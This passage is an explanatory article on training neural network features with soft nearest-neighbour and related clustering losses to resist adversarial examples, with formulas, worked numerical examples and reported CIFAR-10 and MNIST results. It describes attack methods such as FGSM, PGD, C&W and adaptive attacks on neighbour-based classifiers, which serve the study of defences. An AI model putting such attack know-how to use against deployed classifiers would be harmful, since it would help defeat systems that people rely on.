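# Training neural network features with soft nearest-neighbour losses to resist adversarial examples

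## Adversarial examples and classification by nearest neighbours in a network's features

One way researchers have tried to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, is to train with a soft nearest-neighbour loss. The loss changes which images lie close together in a neural network's features, the numbers the network computes on the way from an image to a label. This matters for methods that classify an image, or decide whether to trust a classification, by looking up the training images with the most similar features.

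### Small changes and how to measure them

The best-known demonstration of adversarial examples is in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They shifted each pixel of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet gave it a different label, although the two pictures look the same to a person. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they used a larger shift of a quarter of the range from black to white, and one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

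Adversarial examples can be explained mostly by arithmetic. If a unit adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*, then shifting every input by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by ε*mn*. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the total change grows with the number of pixels, and an image has thousands. A deep network contains many such sums, so its features can change a lot while the image hardly changes.

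Any claim of resistance therefore needs a limit on what the attacker may do. Write the image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and the perturbation as a list of differences δ. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

- the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), also written L2;
- the largest change to any single pixel value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, also written L∞.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, perturbations are usually limited to 8/255 in the L∞ norm (about 3% of the pixel range) or 0.5 in the L2 norm. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit.

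Researchers measure resistance in one of two ways. Some set a limit on the size of the change and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. Others find the smallest change that fools the model on each image and report the average size, called the mean perturbation norm. A weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is on either measure. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that an attack can only establish an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack might fool the model with a smaller change.

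### Attackers and their methods

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and anything else the defence relies on. This attacker can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the model's loss (usually cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the model gives the right class). A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, or may not even be able to do that. Such an attacker can still use a transferred attack, because an adversarial example built against one model often fools another. The attacker trains or borrows a substitute network, attacks it with full access, and sends the resulting examples to the target.

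Four attacks recur in the experiments on neighbour losses. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss *L*, giving *x* + ε·sign(∇ₓ*L*). BIM, the basic iterative method that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many smaller steps and clips the image after each one to keep every pixel within ε of its original value. PGD, projected gradient descent, is in its usual L∞ form BIM started from a random point within ε of the original image. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest successful change δ by minimising ‖δ‖ + *c*·*f*(*x* + δ), where *f* is at most zero exactly when the attack succeeds and the constant *c* is chosen by binary search.

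### Features and the neighbour vote

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the list that a hidden layer computes for an image is the image's features, or representation, at that layer. Early layers tend to detect simple shapes and colours, while later layers tend to detect parts of objects. The last layer turns the final features into one score per class, called a logit, and the network labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

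A neighbour classifier does away with that last layer and works as follows.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, then freeze its weights.
2. Run every training image through it and store the features from a chosen hidden layer, along with the image's label.
3. For a new image, compute the features at the same layer and find the *k* stored vectors that lie closest.
4. Take a vote among the labels of those *k* neighbours.

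"Closest" can mean Euclidean distance or the angle between vectors, and the two give the same ranking when all vectors have the same length. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) raised accuracy on clean MNIST digits from 95.74% to 98.83% by taking the nearest-neighbour vote on a network's features instead of the raw pixels. The network by itself scored 99.24%.

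To fool the nearest-neighbour vote, an attacker has to move the image's features nearer to training points of a wrong class than to points of the right one. The difficulty depends on the margin, which is how much farther away the nearest wrong-class point is than the nearest right-class point, and on the sensitivity, which is how far a small change to the pixels can move the features. Changing the training can affect both, and a wider margin helps little if the sensitivity increases even more.

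Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, ran the search at every layer instead of one. They reasoned that an adversarial perturbation grows as it passes through the network, so an attacked image may still have neighbours from its own class in the early layers when its neighbours in later layers come from another class. Disagreement among the neighbours can therefore signal an attack. For each candidate label, the system counts the neighbours, over all layers, that carry a different label. It then computes the share of held-out, correctly labelled calibration images whose own count is at least as high. The label with the largest share becomes the prediction, and that share is the prediction's credibility. For example, if 30 neighbours disagree with the predicted label, and 600 of 750 calibration images have 30 or more neighbours that disagree with their own labels, the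 credibility is 0.8. Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer, cosine similarity, and 750 or 850 calibration images depending on the dataset. Clean accuracy changed little, from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These accuracies do not measure how well low credibility detects attacks.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence has nothing to do with neighbours. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the current state of the model, trains on them, and keeps generating new ones as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

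min over θ of the average, over training images (*x*, *y*), of [ max over allowed δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and *y* for the correct label. The inner part is the attack and the outer part is the training. The quality of the inner attack matters a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large ε had no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD instead.

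Their CIFAR-10 results also show how much the choice of attacker matters. The adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. Under seven-step PGD with a limit of 8/255, its accuracy depended on where the attack came from:

| Source of the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
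| A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

Twenty steps of a white-box attack reduced the network's accuracy to 45.8%, though the network would have seemed nearly immune if tested with only the last of these attacks.

Adversarial training, with which any alternative defence must compete, has improved greatly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the RobustBench leaderboard lists for the 8/255 limit. The most robust of them has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. On average, the models' clean accuracy is still 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

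### Defences that only look strong

Many alternatives have looked competitive and later failed, often because of gradient masking. A defence masks its gradients when they are of no use for finding adversarial examples that still exist. The attack then fails, which raises the measured robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not rely on it. The problem persists, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) counts masking among the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and later fails.

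A network can block gradient-based attacks such as PGD without being designed to. If it is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 model with this property by a constant. This changed none of the model's decisions but made PGD far more effective. A loss that pushes classes far apart could plausibly have the same side effect, so a gain against PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness.

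Athalye and colleagues list symptoms to look for, such as one-step attacks beating many-step attacks, or black-box attacks beating white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Another symptom is that an attacker with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails. A defence with none of these symptoms may still be vulnerable, and the more demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The inventors had commonly reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that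 working this out cannot be automated.

The vote in a nearest-neighbour classifier masks gradients by construction. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the *k* nearest neighbours the same, so the vote does not change and the gradient is zero. When one neighbour replaces another, the result can jump. An attacker who knows about the neighbour search can get around this. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the vote with a smooth function, in which a training point's influence fades gradually with distance, and ran gradient descent on that. They also gave their attacker the stored training set, which serves the same role in a neighbour classifier as the weights do in a network.

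A neighbour-aware attack optimises against the neighbour search and not only against the network's output. Such attacks vary in strength. Papernot and McDaniel had tried one that pulled an image's first-layer features towards those of a training image from another class. In Sitawarin and Wagner's tests on MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 0.2, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors kept 88.91% accuracy under that attack but only 17.44% under the smoothed attack.

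Researchers commonly compare defences using AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks with all settings fixed in advance: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the white-box attack FAB and the black-box Square Attack. They measured lower robust accuracy than previously reported for nearly all of the more than 50 published models they tested, and proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. None of the four attacks was designed to target a neighbour search, so a network's good AutoAttack score is only weak evidence that a nearest-neighbour vote over its features is robust.

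### Training for the search

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors changes how a network makes its predictions but not how it is trained. Papernot and Frosst say this in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, and they do not claim that the underlying network has become robust. Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the correct class at the output. It does not require images of one class to lie near each other in a hidden layer, or an image to keep its neighbours when a few pixels change, so any suitability the features have for a neighbour search is a by-product. Papernot and Frosst suggested changing the training objective by using the soft nearest-neighbour loss, which measures how readily points pick neighbours of their own class. The question is whether training with this loss makes the search harder to fool, even for an attacker who knows the search is there.

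## How the soft nearest-neighbour loss works

The soft nearest-neighbour loss is a number computed from a set of labelled points. It is low when points lie close to others of their own class and high when points of different classes are mixed together. Its inventors wanted to train nearest-neighbour classifiers and had to overcome the lack of a useful gradient. The neighbours' vote has none because it changes in jumps, which is also a problem for attackers on such classifiers.

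### From a vote to a random draw

Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues (2005), in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, set out to learn a distance measure suited to a nearest-neighbour vote. They multiplied every data point by a matrix *A* and looked for the matrix under which the training points would classify each other best. Because the number of errors also jumps as *A* changes, they replaced the vote with a random draw. Each point draws one other point, with nearer points more likely to come up, and takes over its label. The chance that point *i* draws point *j* is

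*pᵢⱼ* = exp(−‖*Axᵢ* − *Axⱼ*‖²) / [ sum over all *k* ≠ *i* of exp(−‖*Axᵢ* − *Axₖ*‖²) ]

This chance changes smoothly with *A*. Summing *pᵢⱼ* over all the points *j* in *i*'s own class gives *Pᵢ*, the chance that point *i* is labelled correctly. Goldberger and colleagues chose *A* to maximise the sum of the *Pᵢ*, which is the expected number of correctly labelled points. Maximising the sum of log *Pᵢ* instead gave very similar results.

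A matrix can only stretch, rotate and flatten the data. In *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007) replaced the matrix with a neural network that turned each MNIST digit into 30 numbers. A vote among the three nearest neighbours then got 1.00% of the test digits wrong, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine, a leading method of the time. They found that summing each point's chance of drawing a classmate worked slightly better than summing the logarithms of those chances, and suspected that outliers were the reason. If a point's chance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the plain sum falls by less than 0.01, but the sum of logarithms falls by 4.6.

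Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, used the logarithmic version of the loss and added a temperature that divides the distances. Wu, Efros and Yu (2018), in *Improving Generalization via Scalable Neighborhood Component Analysis*, had already divided their similarities by a scale parameter. Frosst and colleagues also applied the loss to hidden layers throughout a classifier, whereas earlier work had applied it only to the final features.

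### The formula

Networks learn from one batch at a time, a small random set of training images. For a batch of *b* images, the loss at temperature *T* is

ℓ(*T*) = −(1/*b*) × [ sum over *i* of log( same*ᵢ* / all*ᵢ* ) ]

where

- same*ᵢ* is the sum of exp(−‖*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*‖²/*T*) over every other image *j* in the batch that has the same label as *i*;
- all*ᵢ* is the same sum over every other image in the batch, whatever its label.

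*zᵢ* is the features of image *i* at the chosen layer. The exponential turns each squared distance into a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.37 at a squared distance of *T*, so √*T* is roughly the radius within which other points have substantial weight. Both sums leave out the image itself, which would otherwise always be its own nearest neighbour. The ratio same*ᵢ*/all*ᵢ* is *Pᵢ*, the chance of drawing another image of the same class, and its negative logarithm is the penalty. The penalty is 0 when that chance is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and keeps growing as it approaches zero.

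Frosst and colleagues call features entangled when this loss is high. When the loss is low, the features are separated.

### Four points on a line

Suppose a batch has two points of class A, at 0 and 1, and two of class B, at 3 and 4. The arrangement is symmetrical, so the points at 0 and 4 have the same loss, and so do the points at 1 and 3. That leaves only two losses to calculate.

| | Point at 0 | Point at 1 |
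|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to its classmate | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distances to class B | 9 and 16 | 4 and 9 |
| *T* = 1: weight of the classmate | 0.3679 | 0.3679 |
| *T* = 1: total weight of class B | 0.0001 | 0.0184 |
| *T* = 1: chance of drawing the classmate | 0.9997 | 0.9523 |
| *T* = 1: loss | 0.0003 | 0.0489 |
| *T* = 10: weight of the classmate | 0.9048 | 0.9048 |
| *T* = 10: total weight of class B | 0.6085 | 1.0769 |
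| *T* = 10: chance of drawing the classmate | 0.5979 | 0.4566 |
| *T* = 10: loss | 0.5143 | 0.7840 |

The average loss is about 0.025 at temperature 1 and 0.65 at temperature 10. At the higher temperature, the point at 1 is more likely to draw from class B than from its own class, although its nearest neighbour is a classmate. As the temperature rises further, all the weights approach 1, so each point's chance of drawing its classmate approaches one in three and the loss approaches ln 3, or about 1.10.

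Swapping two labels puts class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 1 and 4, so every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the wrong class. The loss is about 8.0 at temperature 1 and 1.45 at temperature 10, and it again tends to ln 3 as the temperature rises. At low temperatures the loss depends on the classes of the nearest neighbours, but at very high temperatures it depends only on how many other points share each point's class, so separated and mixed batches with the same class sizes have nearly the same loss.

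### The pull and the push

Training moves the features against the gradient of the loss. To find the gradient for one point *zᵢ*, hold the others still and write that point's term as log all*ᵢ* − log same*ᵢ*. The squared distance ‖*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*‖² has the gradient 2(*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*), and the chain rule then gives a downhill step of

(2/*T*) × [ Σ *qᵢⱼ*(*zⱼ* − *zᵢ*) − Σ *pᵢₖ*(*zₖ* − *zᵢ*) ]

The first sum runs over classmates *j* and the second over all other points *k*. As before, *pᵢₖ* is the chance of drawing point *k*, now with the temperature included, and *qᵢⱼ* = *pᵢⱼ*/*Pᵢ* is the chance of drawing *j* given that the draw is a classmate. The first sum pulls the point towards its classmates, and the second pushes it away from all other points. Each sum gives most weight to the nearest of its points. Wu and colleagues derived the same form for cosine similarity.

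Classmates appear in both sums, and part of the pull cancels part of the push. Collecting the terms leaves

(2/*T*) × (1 − *Pᵢ*) × (*sᵢ* − *wᵢ*)

where *sᵢ* is the weighted average position of the classmates and *wᵢ* that of the wrong-class points. The direction runs from the wrong class towards the right one, and the size depends on 1 − *Pᵢ*, the chance of a wrong draw. In the example at temperature 1, the point at 1 gets a step of 2 × 0.0477 × (0 − 3.007), or about −0.29, which takes it away from class B. The step for the point at 0 is only about −0.0013, because that point was already almost certain to draw its classmate. (The other points' terms also depend on *zᵢ* and add pulls and pushes of the same kind.) Maximising the plain sum of the *Pᵢ* would multiply each step by a further factor of *Pᵢ*. That factor nearly vanishes for a point stranded among another class, so the plain sum largely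 gives up on outliers and the logarithmic loss keeps pulling them back.

This also limits the margin the loss can produce at a fixed temperature. Suppose a point has one same-class neighbour and one wrong-class neighbour. Once the squared distance to the wrong-class neighbour is 5*T* greater than that to the same-class neighbour, the chance of drawing the wrong-class neighbour is 0.7%, and the loss has almost no gradient left to widen the gap.

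### Why a class can keep two clusters

Suppose half of a class lies around 0 and the other half around 10, with another class between them. At temperature 1, a point of the same class has a weight of 0.37 at distance 1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at distance 10, so the far cluster exerts effectively no pull. Each point already has neighbours from its own class close by, so the probability of sampling one is high and the loss is low even if the two clusters stay far apart.

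Frosst and colleagues showed this in a toy experiment. They scattered 200 points in a plane, gave them random labels from four classes, and ran gradient descent directly on the coordinates to reduce the loss. The classes became more isolated. When they instead drew the points of each class from two separate clouds, gradient descent preserved both clouds in every class. Because the experiment had no network and each point could move freely, it shows which arrangements reduce the loss, not what a network can achieve on new images.

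The result also depends on the temperature. At *T* = 1,000, a point of the same class at distance 10 has a weight of 0.90, nearly the same as a nearby one, so the loss also pulls the point toward the far cluster.

Other training methods pull each class into a single cluster. Globerson and Roweis (2005), in *Metric Learning by Collapsing Classes*, tried to bring all the examples of a class to one point. Wu and colleagues point out that an ordinary output layer has a similar tendency, because it gives each class one list of weights and training aligns every image of the class with that list. A neighbour vote only needs each image to have enough images of its own class nearby, so photographs of cars can form two clusters, one of front views and one of side views.

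Ignoring distant classmates can reduce accuracy in some settings. *Geometric Mean Improves Loss For Few-Shot Learning* (Wu and Kobayashi, 2025) studied networks that must recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. It replaced the logarithm of the summed chances with the average of their logarithms, which penalises any classmate whose chance is close to zero and so pulls on all of them. With one labelled example for each of five new classes, accuracy on the miniImageNet photographs rose from 62.68% to 65.51%. Tighter classes helped in this test, but it did not include adversarial attacks.

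### Temperature and scale

Multiplying all the features by a constant *c* doesn't change the order of any point's neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour vote gives the same result. The loss at a fixed temperature does change, because every squared distance is multiplied by *c*², which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by *c*². If the four points move from 0, 1, 3 and 4 to 0, 2, 6 and 8, the loss at temperature 10 falls from 0.65 to 0.17.

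A network trained at a fixed temperature can therefore lower its loss just by making its features larger. This gives no protection against an attacker. Doubling the features doubles both the margin and the sensitivity, so the same change to the pixels still crosses the same share of the margin. Goldberger and colleagues had noticed the effect of scale and used it. Their method learned the overall size of *A*, and so also learned how many neighbours effectively counted, because a larger *A* concentrates the draw on fewer points.

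Frosst and colleagues removed the dependence on scale by taking the lowest value of the loss over all temperatures:

ℓ′ = min over *T* > 0 of ℓ(*T*)

Their paper prints "arg min", which would be the temperature at which the minimum occurs, but the surrounding text describes the minimum value, as does Google's patent on the same method, *Neural network training using the soft nearest neighbor loss*. The paper also lets *T* be any real number, but a negative temperature would give the farthest points the most weight. Rescaling the features by *c* multiplies the temperature at the minimum by *c*² and leaves the minimum value unchanged.

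Frosst and colleagues started the temperature *T* at a preset value and adjusted it by gradient descent each time they computed the loss, rather than searching all temperatures. They found it more stable to learn 1/*T* than *T* itself. The derivative of a point's loss with respect to 1/*T* is the weighted average squared distance to other points in its class minus the weighted average squared distance to all other points. If the first average is smaller, gradient descent lowers the temperature.

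If every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, the loss falls towards zero as the temperature does, however narrow the margins are. With class A at 0 and 1 and class B at 2.01 and 3.01, for example, the limit is zero, just as it would be with class B at 100 and 101. Minimising the loss exactly over temperature would therefore remove any incentive to widen the margins once the nearest neighbours are right. Stopping after a few gradient steps keeps some incentive to widen them, but how much depends on the starting temperature and the step size, and the loss is then no longer fully independent of scale.

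Scale also matters when researchers use the loss to measure how classes are arranged. Frosst and colleagues compared the hidden layers of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one at a fixed temperature of 100. With the temperature fixed, a difference in the loss can come partly from the size of the features.

### Large layers and cosine distance

A hidden layer of an image network may have thousands of activations. If two images differ by 0.1 in each of 16,384 activations, the squared distance between them is about 164. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds exp(−164) to zero. If this happens for all the points in a batch, both sums in the formula are zero and the loss is undefined.

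For the large layers of a ResNet, a common type of image network, Frosst and colleagues measured the loss with cosine distance, 1 − cos(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*), to keep the calculation stable. Cosine distance lies between 0 and 2 whatever the size of the layer. It also ignores the length of the feature vectors, so rescaling the features does not change the loss, even at a fixed temperature. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the cosine version of the loss equals the Euclidean version computed on normalised features at double the temperature.

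The temperature still has to suit the narrow range. At *T* = 1, the closest possible point counts only e², or about 7.4, times as much as the farthest, so a few nearby points of the same class cannot outweigh many distant points from other classes. Wu and colleagues therefore used much lower temperatures. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the single nearest neighbour gave the correct class 63.87% of the time after training at *T* = 0.1, 67.39% at 0.05 and 66.98% at 0.03.

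### What a batch leaves out

A neighbour classifier searches the whole training set, but the loss uses only the current batch. For an image in a batch of 128 drawn from 50,000 training images, each other training image has a 0.25% chance of being in the same batch, so the batch almost always lacks the nearest wrong-class image in the full set, which an attacker would probably aim for. The loss on a batch can therefore be close to zero even when the full training set contains wrong-class points that an attacker could easily reach.

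Larger batches help. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used batches of 5,000 for this stage of training. Laenen and Bertinetto's *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* (2020) tested the same loss, without a temperature, in few-shot experiments with batches of 128, 256 and 512. Using more pairs of images generally gave better accuracy, though the balance of classes in the batch mattered too. The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, from 8,128 in a batch of 128 to 130,816 in one of 512.

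Wu and colleagues stored the features of every training image and updated an image's entry each time it came up in training. The stored features are always slightly out of date, but each image can be compared with the entire set. Training took about 30% longer. With ResNet-50, classifying each image by its single nearest neighbour gave 74.34% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.35% using the features of an ordinarily trained network. This is good evidence that the loss makes features more suitable for nearest-neighbour search on clean images.

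The batch also determines what counts as a high loss. If the features carry no information about the class, a point with *n* other points of its class in a batch of *b* has a loss of about ln((*b* − 1)/*n*) at high temperature. This is about 2.4 for 128 images spread evenly over ten classes, and ln 3 for the four points above. Loss values from different batch sizes or datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

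An image may have no classmate in its batch, in which case same*ᵢ* is zero and the loss is infinite. In a batch of 128, this happens to about one or two images in a million with ten equally common classes, but to 28% of images with a hundred. The open-source library rindti adds 0.000001 inside the logarithm, which caps the loss of such an image at about 13.8. Because the cap is constant, the image's term contributes nothing to the gradient. Another solution is to compose each batch so that every class in it appears at least twice.

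### Adding the loss to ordinary training

A classifier still has to produce the right label, so Frosst and colleagues combined the loss with cross-entropy:

total = cross-entropy + α × [ sum over hidden layers of ℓ′ at that layer ]

The sum covers every layer up to the one before the logits. Training minimises the total, so a positive α penalises a high neighbour loss and separates the classes in the hidden layers, and a negative α rewards a high neighbour loss and entangles them. Frosst and colleagues used a negative α for their main experiments, but the cross-entropy term still pushed the network to separate the classes at the output. The sign convention differs between sources, and Google's patent describes the entangling version with a positive α and puts the minus sign elsewhere in the formula.

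Neither term involves a perturbed image, so any change in the sensitivity of the features from training with either sign of α is a side effect.

When α is negative, minimising over the temperature also prevents the network from increasing the loss without limit by scaling up its features. At a fixed temperature, the loss of a mixed batch has no upper bound. For example, with class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 1 and 4, the loss at temperature 1 is 8.0, and doubling all the coordinates raises it to 32 without mixing the classes any further. If the temperature is adjusted to minimise the loss, it rises as the features grow, and the loss for these four points cannot exceed ln 3 however large the features become.

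## Other losses that cluster classes, and how they fared under attack

The soft nearest-neighbour loss is one of several losses that draw images of the same class together in a network's features and move different classes apart. Researchers proposed two similar losses as defences against adversarial examples and reported that they worked even without adversarial training. Other researchers then attacked the published models with stronger methods, and those attacks are a fairly direct test of whether separating the classes protects a network.

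### Losses that compare images with each other

The triplet loss, which Schroff and colleagues used for face recognition in 2015, works on three images at a time: an anchor *a*, a classmate *p* and an image *n* from another class. Its formula is

max(0, ‖*zₐ* − *zₚ*‖² − ‖*zₐ* − *zₙ*‖² + *m*)

where *m* is a gap chosen in advance. The loss is zero once the squared distance to the wrong-class image exceeds the squared distance to the classmate by at least *m*. Suppose again that class A has points at 0 and 1 and class B has points at 3 and 4. If the anchor is the point at 1, the squared distance is 1 to its classmate and 4 to the nearest point of class B. The loss is then zero for *m* = 2, and 2 for *m* = 5. Larger features would satisfy any fixed gap, so users of the loss commonly scale every feature vector to length 1.

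The triplet loss favours different arrangements depending on how the triplets are chosen. If *p* is a random classmate, all classmates have to be nearer than all images from other classes, which favours one compact cluster per class. If *p* is always the nearest classmate, a class can stay in several clusters. Training on every triplet is impractical, since 50,000 images in ten equal classes form about 11 trillion of them.

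The supervised contrastive loss, which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares each image with its whole batch at once. For an image *i* with *n* classmates in the batch, and features of length 1, the loss is

−(1/*n*) × [ sum over classmates *j* of log *pᵢⱼ* ]

where *pᵢⱼ* = exp(*zᵢ*·*zⱼ*/τ) / [ sum over all *k* ≠ *i* of exp(*zᵢ*·*zₖ*/τ) ]

Here *zᵢ*·*zⱼ* is the dot product and τ is a temperature. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and *pᵢⱼ* equals the chance of drawing *j* in the soft nearest-neighbour loss at temperature 2τ.

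### One near classmate or all of them

The two losses use the same chances and differ only in the order of two operations. The soft nearest-neighbour loss adds up the chances of drawing each classmate, then takes the logarithm of the total. The supervised contrastive loss takes the logarithm of each chance, then averages the results. The two values differ greatly when some classmates are far away. The table gives both losses for an image with two classmates and a 2% chance of drawing the wrong class.

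| | One near, one far | Both equally near |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of drawing the two classmates | 0.9799 and 0.0001 | 0.49 and 0.49 |
| Soft nearest-neighbour loss | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 4.62 | 0.71 |

One near classmate is enough for the soft nearest-neighbour loss. The supervised contrastive loss stays high until every classmate is near. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the supervised contrastive loss always exceeds the other by at least ln *n*, and by exactly ln *n* only when all the classmates are equally likely draws. (Wu and Kobayashi made the same switch, from the log of a sum to an average of logs, in their few-shot experiments.)

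The gradients differ in the same way. The soft nearest-neighbour loss pulls an image towards each of the other images of its class in proportion to the probability of drawing that one as its neighbour. At τ = 0.1, the pull towards one whose feature vector points in the same direction is about 22,000 times as strong as the pull towards one whose vector is at right angles. The supervised contrastive loss pulls the image equally hard towards both.

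Jeong and Hero (2025), in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, make this explicit by rewriting the loss for one image as

−*zᵢ*·*cᵢ*/τ + log [ sum over all *k* ≠ *i* of exp(*zᵢ*·*zₖ*/τ) ]

where *cᵢ* is the average of the classmates' features. The first term aligns the image with the centre of its class, and the second spreads the images of the batch apart. A class in two distant clusters has its centre somewhere between them, so the first term draws both clusters inwards. The supervised contrastive loss therefore favours one cluster per class, whereas the soft nearest-neighbour loss at a low temperature can leave a class in several.

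### Class collapse

Pulling every image towards the centre of its class can leave all the images of a class at a single point. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines class collapse as zero variance among the features of a class. It describes a family of feature arrangements that always includes one with the lowest possible supervised contrastive loss, and derives the variance within and between classes for that arrangement. Whether the classes collapse depends on the training settings, and the paper gives guidelines for avoiding it. The variances measured on synthetic and real data matched the formulas.

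Jeong and Hero trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the supervised contrastive loss but gave it only two labels, animal and vehicle. They then fitted a linear classifier on the features to recover the ten original classes, and it got 74.39% of images right. If the network had mapped every image to one of two points, no classifier could have scored above 20%, so the features had evidently kept a lot of detail within each class that the two labels did not require.

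If each class collapsed completely, all its stored features would coincide. The *k* nearest neighbours would then normally agree for any *k*, so a neighbour search would do little more than find the nearest class centre. (Networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy approach a similar state, known as neural collapse, late in training.) To change the prediction, an attacker would have to move an image's features past the halfway point between two centres. The difficulty would still depend on how sensitive the features are to changes in the image.

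### Losses that pull towards class centres

Some losses compare an image's features with a centre for its class instead of with the features of other images. Wen and colleagues proposed the original centre loss in 2016. It is half the squared distance from an image's features to the centre of its class, and the centres move along with the features during training. Shrinking all the features and centres to zero would minimise this loss, so users have to combine it with cross-entropy.

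Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, removed that solution by fixing the centres before training. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is

½‖*z* − *μ*‖²

where *μ* is the preset centre for the image's class. All the centres have the same length, which was 10 in the main experiments, and their directions make the smallest angle between any two centres as large as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Ten centres of length 10 all lie 14.9 apart, at angles of about 96°. The formula needs no term to push the classes apart, because the centres already are, and the favoured arrangement is one tight ball of features around each. The network labels an image by the nearest centre.

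Pang and colleagues based their argument for the loss on earlier work showing that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. They reasoned that packing features densely would give the classifier enough examples near each image to learn from. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, and by their analysis it lets features spread thinly.

The prototype conformity loss comes from Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. It also gives each class a centre, or prototype, but trains the prototypes together with the network. With *K* classes, features *f*, the prototype *w* of the image's own class and the prototypes *wⱼ* of the others, the loss for one image is

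‖*f* − *w*‖ − (1/(*K* − 1)) × [ sum over other classes *j* of ( ‖*f* − *wⱼ*‖ + ‖*w* − *wⱼ*‖ ) ]

The first term pulls the image towards its own prototype. The two terms in the sum push the image away from the other prototypes and the prototypes away from each other. The loss again favours one tight cluster per class, with the clusters as far apart as possible. Mustafa and colleagues added this loss to cross-entropy and applied it at three depths in a 110-layer ResNet, through small side branches that turn a hidden layer's output into a shorter list of features.

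They justified the loss with a guarantee. Suppose an attacker can move an image's features by at most λ, and the features of any two images of different classes are more than 2λ apart. The regions the attacker can reach from those two images then cannot overlap, and the attack fails. The reasoning is sound, but the loss only acts on the distance between classes and does not limit λ, the sensitivity of the features. Once the loss is negative, training can keep lowering it just by enlarging all the features and prototypes, which gives no protection.

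### What the inventors reported on CIFAR-10

Both groups reported large gains without adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Their network's accuracy was 90.45% on clean images, 67.7% against FGSM, 32.6% against BIM and 27.2% against ten-step PGD. A network trained with cross-entropy alone scored 0.01% against PGD. Applying the loss at three depths seemed to help, since accuracy against PGD was only 13.56% when the loss was applied at the last depth alone.

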